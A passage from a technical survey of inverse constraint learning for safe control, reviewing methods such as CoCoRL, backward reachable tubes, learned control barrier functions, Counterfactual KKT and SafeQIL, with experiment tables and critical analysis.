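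The demonstrators were programs. The researchers gave each one a destination and random preferences about speed and heading, then optimized its driving under the four budgets. CoCoRL's only input was how much each one sped, tailgated, collided and left the road.

The experiment had three settings. In the first, the tasks and the traffic stayed the same. In the second, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new policy had to go straight. In the third, the other drivers kept large distances during the demonstrations but drove aggressively in the test.

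| Setting | CoCoRL | Inverse reinforcement learning | Idealized imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, same traffic | safe | fairly high reward, often unsafe | safe, higher reward than CoCoRL |
| From turning to going straight | safe | violations much more frequent | much lower reward, since no demonstrator went straight |
| From careful to aggressive traffic | safe | often unsafe | unsafe |

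CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. Each setting was repeated five times at random, far fewer than on the grids. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, because crashing also lowered their reward, but they broke the speed limit and the safe distance when doing so raised it. Lindner and colleagues attribute the extra violations in the second setting to a penalty whose size no longer suited the new reward.

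CoCoRL's success at going straight depended on the choice of features. The simulator also provides a feature for each of the three destinations. If the researchers had included these, every demonstrator in the second setting would have had a total of zero on the feature for going straight, and the hull would have excluded every policy that goes straight. By leaving them out, the researchers assumed that the direction of travel does not affect safety. They note that the method can also work with all the features but then needs more varied demonstrations.

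The optimizer sometimes failed to find any policy inside the hull, particularly when the hull was small. It samples random driving controllers and ranks them first by how many budgets they exceed, then by how much, and finally by reward. It then samples again near the best ones. When this search found no acceptable policy, CoCoRL fell back on a controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward. These fallbacks count as safe in the results, so a low violation rate with few demonstrations partly reflects cars that stopped before the intersection. The researchers checked the policies found inside the hull, and all of them obeyed the true budgets.

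The researchers supplied the fallback, standing still, because they knew it was safe at this intersection. A designer would need a different fallback for a motorway.

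## Demonstrations from several tasks, and what the learned constraint describes

CoCoRL does not need to know the rewards, but it can guarantee safety only for policies inside the convex hull of the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner only repeats earlier behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. This criticism is too harsh when the features are coarse, as in the driving simulator, but fairer when every state has its own feature.

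Multi-task inverse constraint learning assumes that the learner knows the reward of each demonstrated task. The learner looks for a single constraint that explains why the demonstrators passed up higher rewards, then applies it to new tasks. The method's guarantee covers how safely the resulting policies behave, but does not certify individual states as safe.

### A game between two programs

The method is a game between two programs, a policy player and a constraint player. They take turns:

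1. For each task, the policy player finds the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the current constraint.
2. The constraint player picks the constraint that best separates the policy player's policies from the demonstrators' policies.

Let J(π, c) be the expected total cost of policy π under constraint c. The constraint player chooses c to maximize the sum of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) over all tasks and all earlier rounds, where π_E is the demonstrator's policy for the task. It may choose only constraints that every demonstrator satisfies. An extra term discourages extreme choices to keep the constraint from swinging back and forth between rounds.

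In the commuter's town, the game starts without a constraint, so the policy player drives over the bridge and arrives in 10 minutes. The commuter never uses the lane, the bridge or the market square, so the constraint player forbids all three. The fastest remaining route is the commuter's own, and the game ends. If the delivery van's errand is added as a second task, the constraint player can forbid only the bridge, because the van driver uses both the lane and the square.

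For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator. That policy's true cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. The reward guarantee holds because the single-task version lets the policy player incur as much cost as the demonstrator does, so it could always copy the demonstrator.

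The safety part relies on the constraint player's algorithm, whose choices over many rounds do almost as well as any fixed constraint would have, including the true one. In each round, the policy player's policy is at least as safe as the demonstrator's under that round's constraint. If the policies were much less safe than the demonstrator's under the true constraint, the constraint player would have done far better by choosing the true constraint every time, which contradicts the algorithm's guarantee. The true constraint must be among the candidates, as in the proofs for grids and boxes, but the players don't have to identify it.

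### Why a single task forbids too much

Reinforcement learning programs often receive a bonus for acting somewhat randomly, known as entropy regularization, so that they keep exploring. In the town, a policy player with this bonus occasionally turns into each of the ten side streets, which the commuter never does. The constraint player can therefore separate the two better by forbidding all ten side streets as well as the bridge route. The commuter never violates the resulting constraint, but anyone who lives in a side street would have to violate it to get home.

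Demonstrations from more tasks remove these needless prohibitions, as the van's errand did for the lane and the square. The bridge stays forbidden no matter how many errands the learner observes, because every driver avoids it.

Kim and colleagues prove that if tasks come at random from a fixed distribution and the learner has seen enough of them, its policies will be nearly as safe and nearly as rewarding as the demonstrators' when averaged over new tasks. Because this guarantee holds only on average, an unusual errand could still lead the learner over an unsafe bridge that no earlier errand had made attractive. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery of the constraint too strong a goal because it would require an enormous variety of demonstrations.

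### An ant and a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, which earned reward for moving forward. In one task, the ant had to keep its speed at or below 0.75, and in the other, stay on one side of a sloping line. They gave the learner 20 recorded trajectories and specified which quantity the limit applied to and that the constraint was linear. After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was off by 0.006 and the slope of the line had no measurable error.

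Kim and colleagues compared these results with their own adaptation of the sampling method by Chou and colleagues. The trajectories had more than 1,000 steps in a 30-dimensional state space, which is too many for hit-and-run sampling, so they searched for better policies instead and replaced the integer program with a regression. The adapted method's estimates were off by 0.246 for the speed limit and by 0.311 for the slope, whose true value was 0.5. The comparison shows the benefit of repeated rounds over a single estimate, but it provides little evidence about the original method.

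The multi-task test took place in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, 36 of which were wall. The ant could walk through walls but incurred a cost of 1 for each step inside one. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal cell in the rightmost column and two starting points. The learned constraint was a neural network that took the ant's position as input. Kim and colleagues averaged its output over each cell and marked the cell as wall if the average was above a threshold.

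| How the learner used the demonstrations | Free cells marked as wall (out of 64) |
|---|---|
| One task only | 15 |
| Ten separate constraints, averaged | 16 |
| Ten separate constraints, a cell is wall if any one marks it | 33 |
| One constraint for all ten tasks | 0 |

None of the four constraints missed a real wall. The single-task constraint marked seven of the ten goal cells as wall, so it would have made most of the other tasks impossible. Averaging the separate constraints does not help, because most of them may mark a free cell as wall if only one or two tasks lead through it. The shared constraint was right in every cell, although the learner never entered the real maze during training. However, the ten tasks together covered the free space well. A maze with a free corridor that led to none of the goals would have been a harder test.

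### States from which failure is inevitable

A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away has not crashed yet, but it can no longer brake in time. Safe drivers never get into this state, so a learner that forbids whatever safe drivers avoid will forbid it too. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, work out what this implies for the learned constraint.

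The failure set contains the states in which the accident has already happened, such as all positions inside a tree. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and the states from which a given system can no longer avoid entering it. Unlike the failure set, the tube depends on the system's brakes, steering and speed.

Their lemma compares two drivers who have the same car and the same goal. One must avoid only the failure set, and the other must avoid the whole tube. The lemma states that the best policies for both are the same:

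1. The first driver never enters the tube, because failure would follow.
2. The second driver never enters the failure set, because it is part of the tube.

The two rules therefore allow the same policies. Even unlimited safe demonstrations cannot show whether a driver's rule was "don't hit the tree" or "don't get into a state from which you will hit the tree".

In an unpredictable environment, the lemma in the first step applies only to demonstrators who guard against the worst case. Qadri and colleagues define the tube for the worst possible disturbance, such as the strongest gust of wind at the worst moment, so a driver who is lucky with the wind may cross part of the tube unharmed. The lemma also requires trips that last long enough for an inevitable crash to happen.

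Their theorem shows that a single round of the game can recover the tube exactly. It makes strong assumptions. The policy player starts without a constraint and acts randomly enough to visit every state. The demonstrator is also entropy-regularized and visits every state outside the tube. The constraint player has unlimited data and may choose any function of the state. The function that best separates the two is then

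c(s) = log( ρ(s) / ρ_E(s) )

where ρ(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the policy player and the demonstrator visit state s. If the policy player spends 2% of its time in a state and the demonstrator 1%, the cost is log 2, or about 0.69. If the demonstrator never enters the state, the cost is infinite. Under the assumptions, this happens in every state of the tube and nowhere else.

Randomness made the single-task constraint in the town too strict, but it does no harm here because the demonstrator also explores every safe state. Real commuters don't explore this way, but Qadri and colleagues add that demonstrations from several tasks can take the place of this exploration. None of the demonstrators ever enters the tube, so it is enough for their combined visits to cover the states outside it.

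### Safe states that nobody visited

With finite data, an unvisited safe state looks the same as a state in the tube. If demonstrators pass through a safe state on one trip in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of 200 recorded trips will include it. The formula then assigns it an infinite cost, as it does to a state from which a crash is inevitable.

If the constraint player treats every state separately, all these errors make the constraint stricter. The constraint then allows only visited states, the same states that the grid method guarantees to be safe. A neural network instead estimates the cost of an unvisited state from similar states, so it can correctly mark unvisited states as safe, but it can also wrongly mark part of the tube as safe. Kim and colleagues relied on this generalization in the maze.

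The lemma applies to any method that learns from safe demonstrations alone. Chou and colleagues could still recover obstacles because they assumed a shape for them. A box of forbidden positions has the same outline at every speed, so it cannot describe a tube that grows with speed. *Inverse Safety Filtering* uses even more prior knowledge, including the exact rule a robot's filter uses to correct its actions. If the obstacle is a circle of known radius, a single correction is enough to calculate its centre.

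### Two cars in the wind

Qadri and colleagues tested their result on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The state was a car's position and heading. Both cars moved forward at 0.6 by default, and wind pushed them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the other car, both limits were 0.7. The agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest wind could push it, while the other could reverse at only 0.1.

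The researchers calculated the true tube for each car on a grid of eight million states. As expected, the tube was larger for the less agile car. They then trained programs that were given the obstacle's location, collected about 200 demonstrations for each car, and ran the multi-task game on those demonstrations. Each learned constraint looked similar to the tube for that car.

This evidence is mostly visual. The paper also reports classification scores averaged over three runs, but labels them as a comparison with the obstacle, not the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to regions that the demonstrations rarely covered. More demonstrations would have taken a lot of computation, because each task requires the policy player to train a complete policy in every round.

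Most earlier experiments used agile systems, which is why researchers had assumed that these methods recover the failure set. A robot that can stop or turn almost instantly has a tube hardly larger than its failure set, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Moving a constraint to another car

The difference matters when a robot uses a constraint learned from a different machine. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, and one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres. Given complete demonstrations, the learner therefore forbids a speed of 20 m/s within 25 metres of a wall if it learned from the first car, and within 50 metres if it learned from the second.

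| Distance from the wall at 20 m/s | Car with strong brakes | Car with weak brakes | Constraint from strong brakes | Constraint from weak brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | can stop | can stop | allows | allows |
| 30 m | can stop | will crash | allows | forbids |
| 20 m | will crash | will crash | forbids | forbids |

The second row contains both kinds of error. For the car with weak brakes, the constraint learned from strong brakes counts some unsafe states as safe. It allows 20 m/s at 30 metres from the wall, but even if the car brakes at once, it will hit the wall at 12.6 m/s. The constraint learned from weak brakes is needlessly strict for the car with strong brakes, requiring it to keep twice the distance it needs. If that car starts at 20 m/s and 40 metres from the wall, no plan satisfies the constraint, although the car could easily stop.

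A planner that looks far enough ahead can avoid the dangerous error. Suppose the planner for the car with weak brakes simulates the whole manoeuvre and checks the borrowed constraint at every moment. If braking starts at 30 metres, the car breaks the constraint after about half a second, travelling at 17.9 m/s with 20 metres left, so the planner rejects the plan. It accepts only plans in which braking starts at least 50 metres from the wall, the distance this car needs to stop. A planner that checks only the next tenth of a second would detect the violation too late.

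In the first version of their paper, Qadri and colleagues warned that a less agile robot using an agile robot's constraint would probably enter unsafe regions. In the later version, they assume that the policy satisfies the constraint over the entire trip, and conclude that a constraint from a fully agile system transfers well. They still expect a constraint from a moderately agile system to be too strict for a less agile one, but the braking example contradicts this. If the more agile car can do everything the other can, the less agile car is also certain to crash once it enters the more agile car's tube, so avoiding that tube rules out nothing the less agile car could have done safely.

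Before this analysis, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* had reported that a constraint learned from the ant transferred to a simple point robot and to an ant with two disabled legs, letting both perform as well as experts. These robots may be able to stop quickly enough for the tube to make little difference.

Qadri and colleagues suggest two ways to make constraints easier to transfer. One is to learn them from features that mean the same for every machine, which is also how Lindner and colleagues could reuse their budgets when the traffic changed. The other is to learn a separate constraint from each of several systems and forbid only the states that all of them forbid. With the two cars, this leaves the 25-metre rule. More agile demonstrators would bring the result closer to the wall itself. However, combining constraints this way is not conservative when they contain errors,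 because a dangerous state counts as safe if even one of them wrongly allows it.

### From a constraint to a safety filter

A tube also has an advantage over a failure set. A robot that knows only where the wall is must plan far ahead to decide when to brake. If it knows its own tube, it only has to avoid crossing the boundary. Control barrier functions make use of this. A barrier function B is positive or zero at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and at every safe state some available action must satisfy

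rate of change of B ≥ −α B

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of B in place of αB.) The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly B may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. For a robot that can change its speed instantly, B can be the distance to the wall. With α equal to 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s when it is 2 metres away, and at 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre away.

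A safety filter applies this condition to a controller that does not account for safety. At each moment, the filter replaces the controller's action with the closest action that satisfies the inequality. If B meets the condition everywhere, a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe.

Constructing B by hand is difficult when nobody can write down the failure set. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, therefore obtain it from the multi-task game. They assume that the learner knows the equations of motion and has a reference controller that pursues the goal without regard for safety. This controller takes the place of the reward. Their procedure repeats four steps:

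1. Simulate the reference controller and label each state as safe or unsafe according to the current learned constraint.
2. Train a neural network B on these labels, with an additional penalty wherever B falls too fast.
3. Simulate the reference controller again, this time with B as a safety filter.
4. Update the constraint so that it better separates these filtered trajectories from the demonstrations.

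To save time, most of the experiments train B only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the program tries a grid of possible actions and, from those that would not break the learned constraint at the next step, takes the one closest to the reference action.

The table shows how often the filtered controllers collided and how often they reached the goal in four simulated tasks. For comparison, Yang and Sibai trained the same kind of barrier function with true safety labels. The last column gives the results for ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the outer edge of the demonstrated states as unsafe.

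| Task (collisions / successes) | Learned constraint | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that sets its velocity directly | 0.0% / 80.6% | 0.0% / 86.2% | 0.0% / 9.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5.0% / 95.0% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69.3% / 6.4% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% | 75.0% / 0.0% |

The learned constraint worked almost as well as the true labels for the pendulum and the car, but the quadrotor crashed into the ground in about one run in six. The shortcut caused some of these crashes, since the collision rate fell to 9.3% when Yang and Sibai retrained B in every round. A filter with no barrier function, which checked the learned constraint only at the next step, had a collision rate of 24.2% even with a fine grid of actions.

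In the first task, the learner also marked the area far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the demonstrations were concentrated around the obstacle. Since this robot can stop instantly, its tube is the same as its failure set, so braking distance cannot explain the error. If a demonstrator departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety, the learner likewise marks the states the demonstrator avoided as unsafe.

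Yang and Sibai acknowledge that neural barrier functions lack the guarantee that mathematically derived ones have. Training enforces the inequality only at sampled states, so B may violate it at others. The results also depend heavily on the threshold above which the learned constraint labels a state unsafe. This threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the tasks, and Yang and Sibai recommend trying several values on validation data. But users who choose the value with the fewest collisions must already be able to recognize a failure, and for a rule like "don't tailgate", how to recognize one may be what they hoped to learn.

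*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) drops the reference controller and the separate constraint. The learner is given only the states the expert passed through. It trains a barrier function directly to separate these states from its own, assuming that the expert's states are safe and its own are unsafe. The learner trained in a simulator with randomly placed obstacles, and the researchers then tested it on a small robot car with four obstacle layouts it had not encountered.

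Each version of the method had 20 runs. Without barrier functions, the two versions collided in 10 and 6 runs and never reached the goal. With barrier functions, neither version collided. The version that planned ahead reached the goal 13 times, and the version that followed a trained policy reached it once. Zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, and a car that makes little progress has fewer chances to collide. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the method may suppress safe behaviour when the expert demonstrates only a few of the possible strategies.

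## Neural network constraints learned without a guarantee

The grid, box and convex hull methods rely only on what is common to every constraint that fits the demonstrations. In most research on inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner instead picks the single constraint that best explains the demonstrations. A neural network can represent such a constraint over more than a hundred state variables, without equations of motion or an assumed shape for the constraint, but there is no proof that the states the learner classifies as safe are safe.

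### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. In symbols, their model gives trajectory ξ under the constraint C the probability

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 otherwise

where R(ξ) is the trajectory's reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R) over all the trajectories that C allows. The number β measures how closely the demonstrator pursues the reward. At zero, all allowed trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows, the demonstrator approaches perfect efficiency. The best constraint has the smallest Z(C), so it is the one that forbids the most probable alternatives without forbidding anything the demonstrators did.

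Suppose the commuter's reward is minus the travel time in minutes, β is 1, and the only routes are the usual one, which takes 14 minutes, and the bridge route, which takes 10. If nothing is forbidden, the commuter has a 1.8% chance of taking the usual route on each trip. The probability of taking it five times in a row is then about one in 500 million, compared with 1 if the bridge is forbidden.

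If there is also a third route of 20 minutes through a side street, the model with the bridge forbidden predicts the usual route on 99.75% of trips. Forbidding the side street as well raises this to 100%, but that small gain is hardly evidence of a prohibition. Scobee and Sastry's rule of stopping when the fit barely improves is meant to leave such streets open. A theorem also guarantees that the prohibitions their procedure picks one by one remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. This guarantee concerns fit and does not limit how many unsafe states the learner overlooks.

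The researchers also tested the procedure on sixteen volunteers, who walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into cells one foot wide. The reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The procedure detected an obstacle in the middle but marked only some of its cells, and it wrongly marked three free cells. The marked cells were enough to keep a walker with the same start and goal away from the rest of the obstacle, but a robot approaching from another side might walk into an unmarked part of it. A lower stopping threshold would have found more of the obstacle but probably also raised more false alarms.

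### From a list of cells to a neural network

A continuous space has too many possible prohibitions to test each one, so *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaced the list of prohibitions with a neural network ζ, which gives each state-action pair a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The product of these numbers along a trajectory measures how permissible the trajectory is.

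As in the method of Subramanian and colleagues, training alternates between an agent that practises in a simulator and the network, which changes in the direction

average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's trajectories

This raises ζ where the demonstrators went and lowers it where only the agent went. Once the agent behaves like the demonstrators, the two averages cancel. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

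The agent's constraint is softer than the one it is meant to represent. This kind of network never outputs exactly 1, so every step carries a small cost. An agent with a budget of zero could do nothing, so the researchers gave it a very small one.

The method worked on a version of the simulated ant whose state has 113 dimensions. The ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point, and the hidden constraint forbade positions below −3 on one axis. Walking backwards is easier for this robot, so without the constraint, an agent walks into the forbidden region. With the learned constraint, the agent performed as well as the expert. In a smaller experiment, the learned constraint stopped an agent from stepping back and forth on a single rewarding tile, which earned more reward than sailing around the track as intended.

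Such a network can fail by forbidding too much, as it did in two comparison methods. When the researchers transferred the learned constraints to other robots, the robots committed no violations but could not do their task, and they earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint entirely.

Multiplying along the trajectory also has a drawback, because the product can be low even when ζ is high at every step. If ζ is 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, the product is only 0.37. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* points out that, because of this multiplication, a single undemonstrated step can cause a whole trajectory to be rated unsafe, which makes the agent overly cautious. The paper also warns of the opposite failure, in which a large reward leads the agent through states that the network rates at about 0.5.

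All this practice requires a simulator. In *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) argue that unlimited trial and error is impractical where collecting data is dangerous and expensive. Their method, ICSDICE, learns from a fixed set of recordings. It looks for patterns of behaviour that would receive more reward than the experts did and treats them as evidence of what is forbidden, much as Chou and colleagues did with sampled trajectories in 2018.

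However, ICSDICE needs a second set of recordings, from policies that may have broken the constraint. The robot benchmark it uses has 50,000 recorded steps from experts and 200,000 from other policies. For a real chemical plant or a car in traffic, someone would have to operate it unsafely to produce the second set.

### Simulated deviations that pay too well

Zhang and colleagues generate the missing bad examples in a learned simulator. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, requires only safe demonstrations and a known reward:

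1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and control.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, add random noise to the controls, and let the network predict where the altered controls would have led. Do this 64 times for each stretch.
3. Keep the altered versions that would have earned more than the demonstrator's own controls from the same starting state.
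4. Train a second network, the constraint, to rate the kept versions as forbidden and the demonstrated states as allowed.

The comparison in step 3 has to look beyond the 24 steps. A driver who doesn't brake for a bend gains a few metres in the next second and then has to recover from being on the verge. The method therefore scores each version by

J = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ²³ r₂₃ + γ²⁴ V(x₂₄)

where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and V estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from the final state x₂₄.

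A lemma justifies treating the kept versions as forbidden. Suppose that the demonstration is the best of all safe trajectories, that the predicted motion is exact, and that V is the highest reward any safe continuation can earn (minus infinity if there is none). If an altered version has a higher J than the demonstrator's controls, it must break the constraint in at least one step, because otherwise the demonstrator would have followed it and continued safely from there.

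Zhang and colleagues do not expect these conditions to hold exactly, and the practical method departs from all of them. The motion model is trained only on safe behaviour, so it is least reliable for the deviations that the method uses it to predict. In the robot experiments, the noise is also so large that more than 60% of the altered control values reach their limits. The demonstrators in the maze experiments follow the shortest path on a coarse grid with a simple steering rule, and some safe trajectories could well have a higher reward than theirs.

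V is also an approximation. A network learns it from the rewards the experts went on to collect, so its training data include no states without a safe continuation. The network may therefore assign a high value to a state from which a crash is inevitable. The method would then label a stretch as forbidden even though the crash comes later. This particular error makes the constraint stricter and pushes it towards the backward reachable tube.

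Step 4 also goes beyond the lemma. The lemma implies that at least one state in the stretch is forbidden, but the training raises the average rating over all of them. Zhang and colleagues checked the predicted states against the true constraints of five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of the kept versions contained a forbidden state, and between 75% and 100% of the individual states in them were forbidden. Up to a quarter of the states used as forbidden examples were therefore allowed. The check does not show whether the real robots would have ended up in the predicted states.

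### Where to draw the line

A constraint learned from deviations alone is useless, so training also uses the demonstrated states, through a loss function based on the KKT conditions. At each step, the loss penalizes an imbalance between the pull of the reward and the push of the constraint. It also penalizes rating a demonstrated state as forbidden, or as allowed but far from the constraint.

The actual KKT conditions link each step to its neighbours. When Zhang and colleagues trained with these links, the loss became infinite or undefined on two robots, and the reward collapsed on the others. They therefore treat each step separately and set the multipliers by a formula instead of solving for them. This makes training stable, but the result no longer solves the KKT conditions, so their exact guarantees do not carry over.

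The table shows the share of the benchmark's 200,000 non-expert steps that each version of the learned constraint allows.

| Robot and hidden constraint | Truly allowed | Deviations only | KKT loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
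| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

The deviations and the KKT loss each correct the other's main error. When trained with deviations only, the network forbids everything, even though it ranks dangerous states above safe ones quite well. When trained with the KKT loss only, it is too permissive for four of the five robots, and its ranking of states for those four is at best slightly better than chance.

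The combined constraint allows less than the true one for every robot, but that does not make it conservative, because an estimate can be smaller than the safe set and still lie partly outside it. For the ant with limited joint speeds, a randomly chosen forbidden state scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed state only 62% of the time. If everything the network allowed were truly allowed, 53 of the 63 percentage points of allowed steps would score below every forbidden step, and the forbidden state would score higher at least 83% of the time. The network must therefore allow some forbidden states.

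### Mazes and simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four two-dimensional mazes with obstacles of different shapes. The overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, again divided by their union, averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, which had also received 7,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour.

This measurement treats the highest-scoring 15% of each map as unsafe for every method. That is fair to methods with different scales, but it tests only whether a method ranks places correctly, not whether it estimates the obstacle's size correctly. If the true region also covered 15% of the map, an overlap of 0.707 would leave about 17% of the obstacle unmarked.

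A planner then used the learned maps to reach the goal from 20 safe starting points. The table shows the share of time steps spent inside the true obstacle.

| Maze | Planner that knows the constraint | Counterfactual KKT | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Even the planner that is given the constraint clips corners in three mazes, because the vehicle does not follow its planned path exactly. This may account for most of the violations in the zigzag maze, but it accounts for none in the disk maze, so the 8% violation rate there comes from the learned map. Results also varied a lot between training runs. In the wide maze, the standard deviation was 12 percentage points, which is larger than the average.

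On the five robots, the policies trained with the new constraint violated the true constraint 34.6% to 96.8% less often than those trained with ICSDICE. The ant with a speed limit improved most, breaking the limit in 2.8 of every 1,000 steps instead of 87.5. The walker still broke its speed limit in 74 of every 1,000 steps. Reward rose for two of the robots and fell for the other three.

Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint learner only on safe data, but they trained the policies on the benchmark's non-expert recordings, which were not all safe, after removing the steps that the learned constraint rated as forbidden. These results do not show how safe a policy would be if it were trained without such recordings.

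The method is also sensitive to the reward. When a neural network trained to predict the reward replaced the known formula, violations by the ant with limited joint speeds rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well reduced this to 67, but a user who lacks the formula usually can't supply its slope.

### Two errors of the same size

Overlap scores and violation counts reveal little about the direction of an estimate's error. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows the direction because the constraint is a single number. They gave the learner the shape of the constraint and one demonstration per robot, and it solved for the number using the KKT conditions and a learned motion model. For two of the robots, they also adapted ICSDICE to estimate the same number.

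| Robot and unknown number | True value | KKT estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, lowest allowed position | −3.0 | −2.98 (strict) | −1.23 (strict) |
| Ant, lowest allowed position | −3.0 | −2.05 (strict) | −3.99 (permissive) |
| Swimmer, squared radius of obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 (strict) | not tested |
| Quadcopter, squared radius of obstacle | 64 | 64 (exact) | not tested |

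The two estimates for the ant are wrong by 0.95 and 0.99, so a score based on the size of the error would be about the same for both, but their effects are very different. With the estimate of −2.05, the ant stays out of a strip of ground that it could safely enter, and it fails at its task if its goal lies in that strip. An ant using −3.99 may walk almost a full unit into forbidden ground without its planner detecting a violation.

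None of the KKT estimates in the table is permissive, but the method does not guarantee this. It picks the number for which the demonstrations come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions, and that number can be above or below the true value. Zhang and colleagues link the ant's error to demonstrations that satisfied the conditions poorly. They also prove that a small change in the learned motion model shifts the estimate by at most a roughly proportional amount, but they do not establish the direction of the shift. ICSDICE was too strict for one robot and too permissive for the other, so a user could not correct it by always shifting its estimates the same way.

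A safety margin can turn a permissive estimate into a strict one. For example, moving both ant estimates up by 1 gives −1.05 and −2.99, which are both safe. But someone who doesn't know the true limit cannot tell how wide the margin has to be. Subramanian and colleagues try to supply this information with a confidence level.

### Caution as a price

SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, makes undemonstrated states look less promising instead of estimating a constraint. A network estimates the probability φ that a state resembles the demonstrated ones, and the agent learns as if a step in that state were worth

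φ × task reward + (1 − φ) × log φ

In a familiar state, φ is near 1 and the agent counts the full task reward. With a task reward of 3, a step is worth 1.15 if φ is 0.5 and −1.8 if φ is 0.1. A reward of 30 would make even that last step attractive, at 0.9. To limit this, SafeQIL also penalizes the agent for expecting more from an unfamiliar state than from the matching demonstrated state.

The trade-off is explicit, so the method is easier to reason about than a constraint with hidden errors. It is still only a penalty, though, and it treats anything unfamiliar as potentially unsafe, even when there is no danger.

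The researchers collected 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks by having people steer the robots with a keyboard. In the table, cost measures contact with hazards and other safety violations, and "unconstrained" refers to an agent that pursues only the reward.

| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
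| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside boundaries | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92%, but its caution lowered its reward, and it was still less safe than the human demonstrators it learned from. They had a cost of zero on all four tasks and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of them.

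Methods that infer an explicit constraint did not do better overall. One of them reached a lower cost than SafeQIL on three tasks, but on the two hardest, its reward fell to −14.1 and −9.1. On the goal task, its cost was 63.0, higher than the cost of the agent that ignored safety.

On the goal task, removing SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the average cost to 45.0, close to the unconstrained level. Removing its limit on expected gains lowered the average cost slightly, to 29.0, but increased the standard deviation between training runs from 2.7 to 14.0.

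More demonstrations generally made the results worse, both for SafeQIL and for the methods compared with it. The researchers collected the additional demonstrations in later sessions, and they suspect that the drivers' habits had changed by then. Similar states would then be paired with conflicting actions, and the learning algorithm could not determine which habit applied.

### Rules about the order of events

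All these methods evaluate one state or one state-action pair at a time. A rule such as "keep away from the blue area until you have reached the green one" doesn't fit this form, because the same spot is forbidden before the visit to green and allowed afterwards. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns these rules as formulas in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

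Their method uses the same kind of two-player game as Kim and colleagues, but a genetic algorithm acts as the constraint player. It starts with a population of simple formulas and repeatedly swaps parts between them, replaces parts or adds operators. A formula scores zero if any demonstration violates it. Otherwise, its score rises with the number of the policy player's earlier trajectories it excludes and falls with its length. As in maximum-likelihood inference, the highest-scoring formula forbids as much as possible of what the demonstrators did not do, and only the preference for short formulas keeps it from forbidding too much.

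The policy player needs a memory because its position doesn't show whether it has already been to the green area. The method converts the formula into a small state machine that tracks progress through the rule, and adds the machine's current state to the agent's observations.

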